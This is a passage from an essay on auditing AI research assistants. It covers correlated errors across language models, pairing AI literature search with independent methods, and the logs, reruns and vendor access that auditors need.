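*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or underlying design. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models, so switching to another company's best model added little independence. The correlation between a leading model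 and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated from the intended ones on 62 tasks. Most of the models had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Independence seems to depend on the task as well as the pair of models, so an auditor should measure it on the task being audited.

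None of these papers measured whether models overlook the same studies in a literature search. The closest evidence is Song and colleagues' finding that 12 models mostly preferred the same sources, which suggests that they would. An auditor would do better to pair an AI assistant with a search that works differently, such as following citations or going through a trial registry by hand. Even a much worse second search can be useful if it makes different mistakes, whereas a weak member of a majority vote can lower the accuracy of the whole panel.

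### Who should run the checks

Flemyng and colleagues hold reviewers responsible for their own use of AI and developers responsible for evaluating their tools, but also recommend considering evaluations by experts with no stake in the result. This division of responsibility makes sense for other AI assistants too. Developers can test a tool on many subjects, but they have a reason to publish flattering results. Scientists can rarely rerun a tool thousands of times, though they can test it on the question that matters to them, using a few known papers or a sample of rejects. Independent evaluators could run the large comparisons once for many users, and journals could require the logs, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

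Keeping logs takes the least work of these safeguards, because the software already handles every query and score and only has to save them. Comparing two searches mostly takes reading time. In the example with 56 shared papers, someone would have to check the 38 that only one search found, along with any irrelevant papers on either list.

Reruns take the most time and money. Gunsilius and colleagues report that an agent sometimes took 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. They therefore run the saved code on every subsample first and use the agent only where a rerun will be most informative, which cut the number of reruns by a factor of three to five. If each agent run cost 50 cents, the 3,000 reruns on the restaurant data would cost $1,500. That is reasonable for a result that might change policy, but too much to spend on every regression in a paper.

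Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and what biases they know of. To run the checks, an auditor also needs the vendor to let them export complete logs, including what the tool rejected, and start each session without any memory of earlier ones. To plant papers or substitute data, the auditor must also control what the search tool returns. Vendors may reasonably want to protect trade secrets and other customers' data. A confidentiality agreement could cover both, as long as it leaves the auditor free to publish unfavourable results.

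The vendor also has to keep the audited version of the model available. If the vendor updates the model halfway through the reruns, the auditor can't tell whether the agent's choices changed because of the data or because of the new model, and will have to start again.
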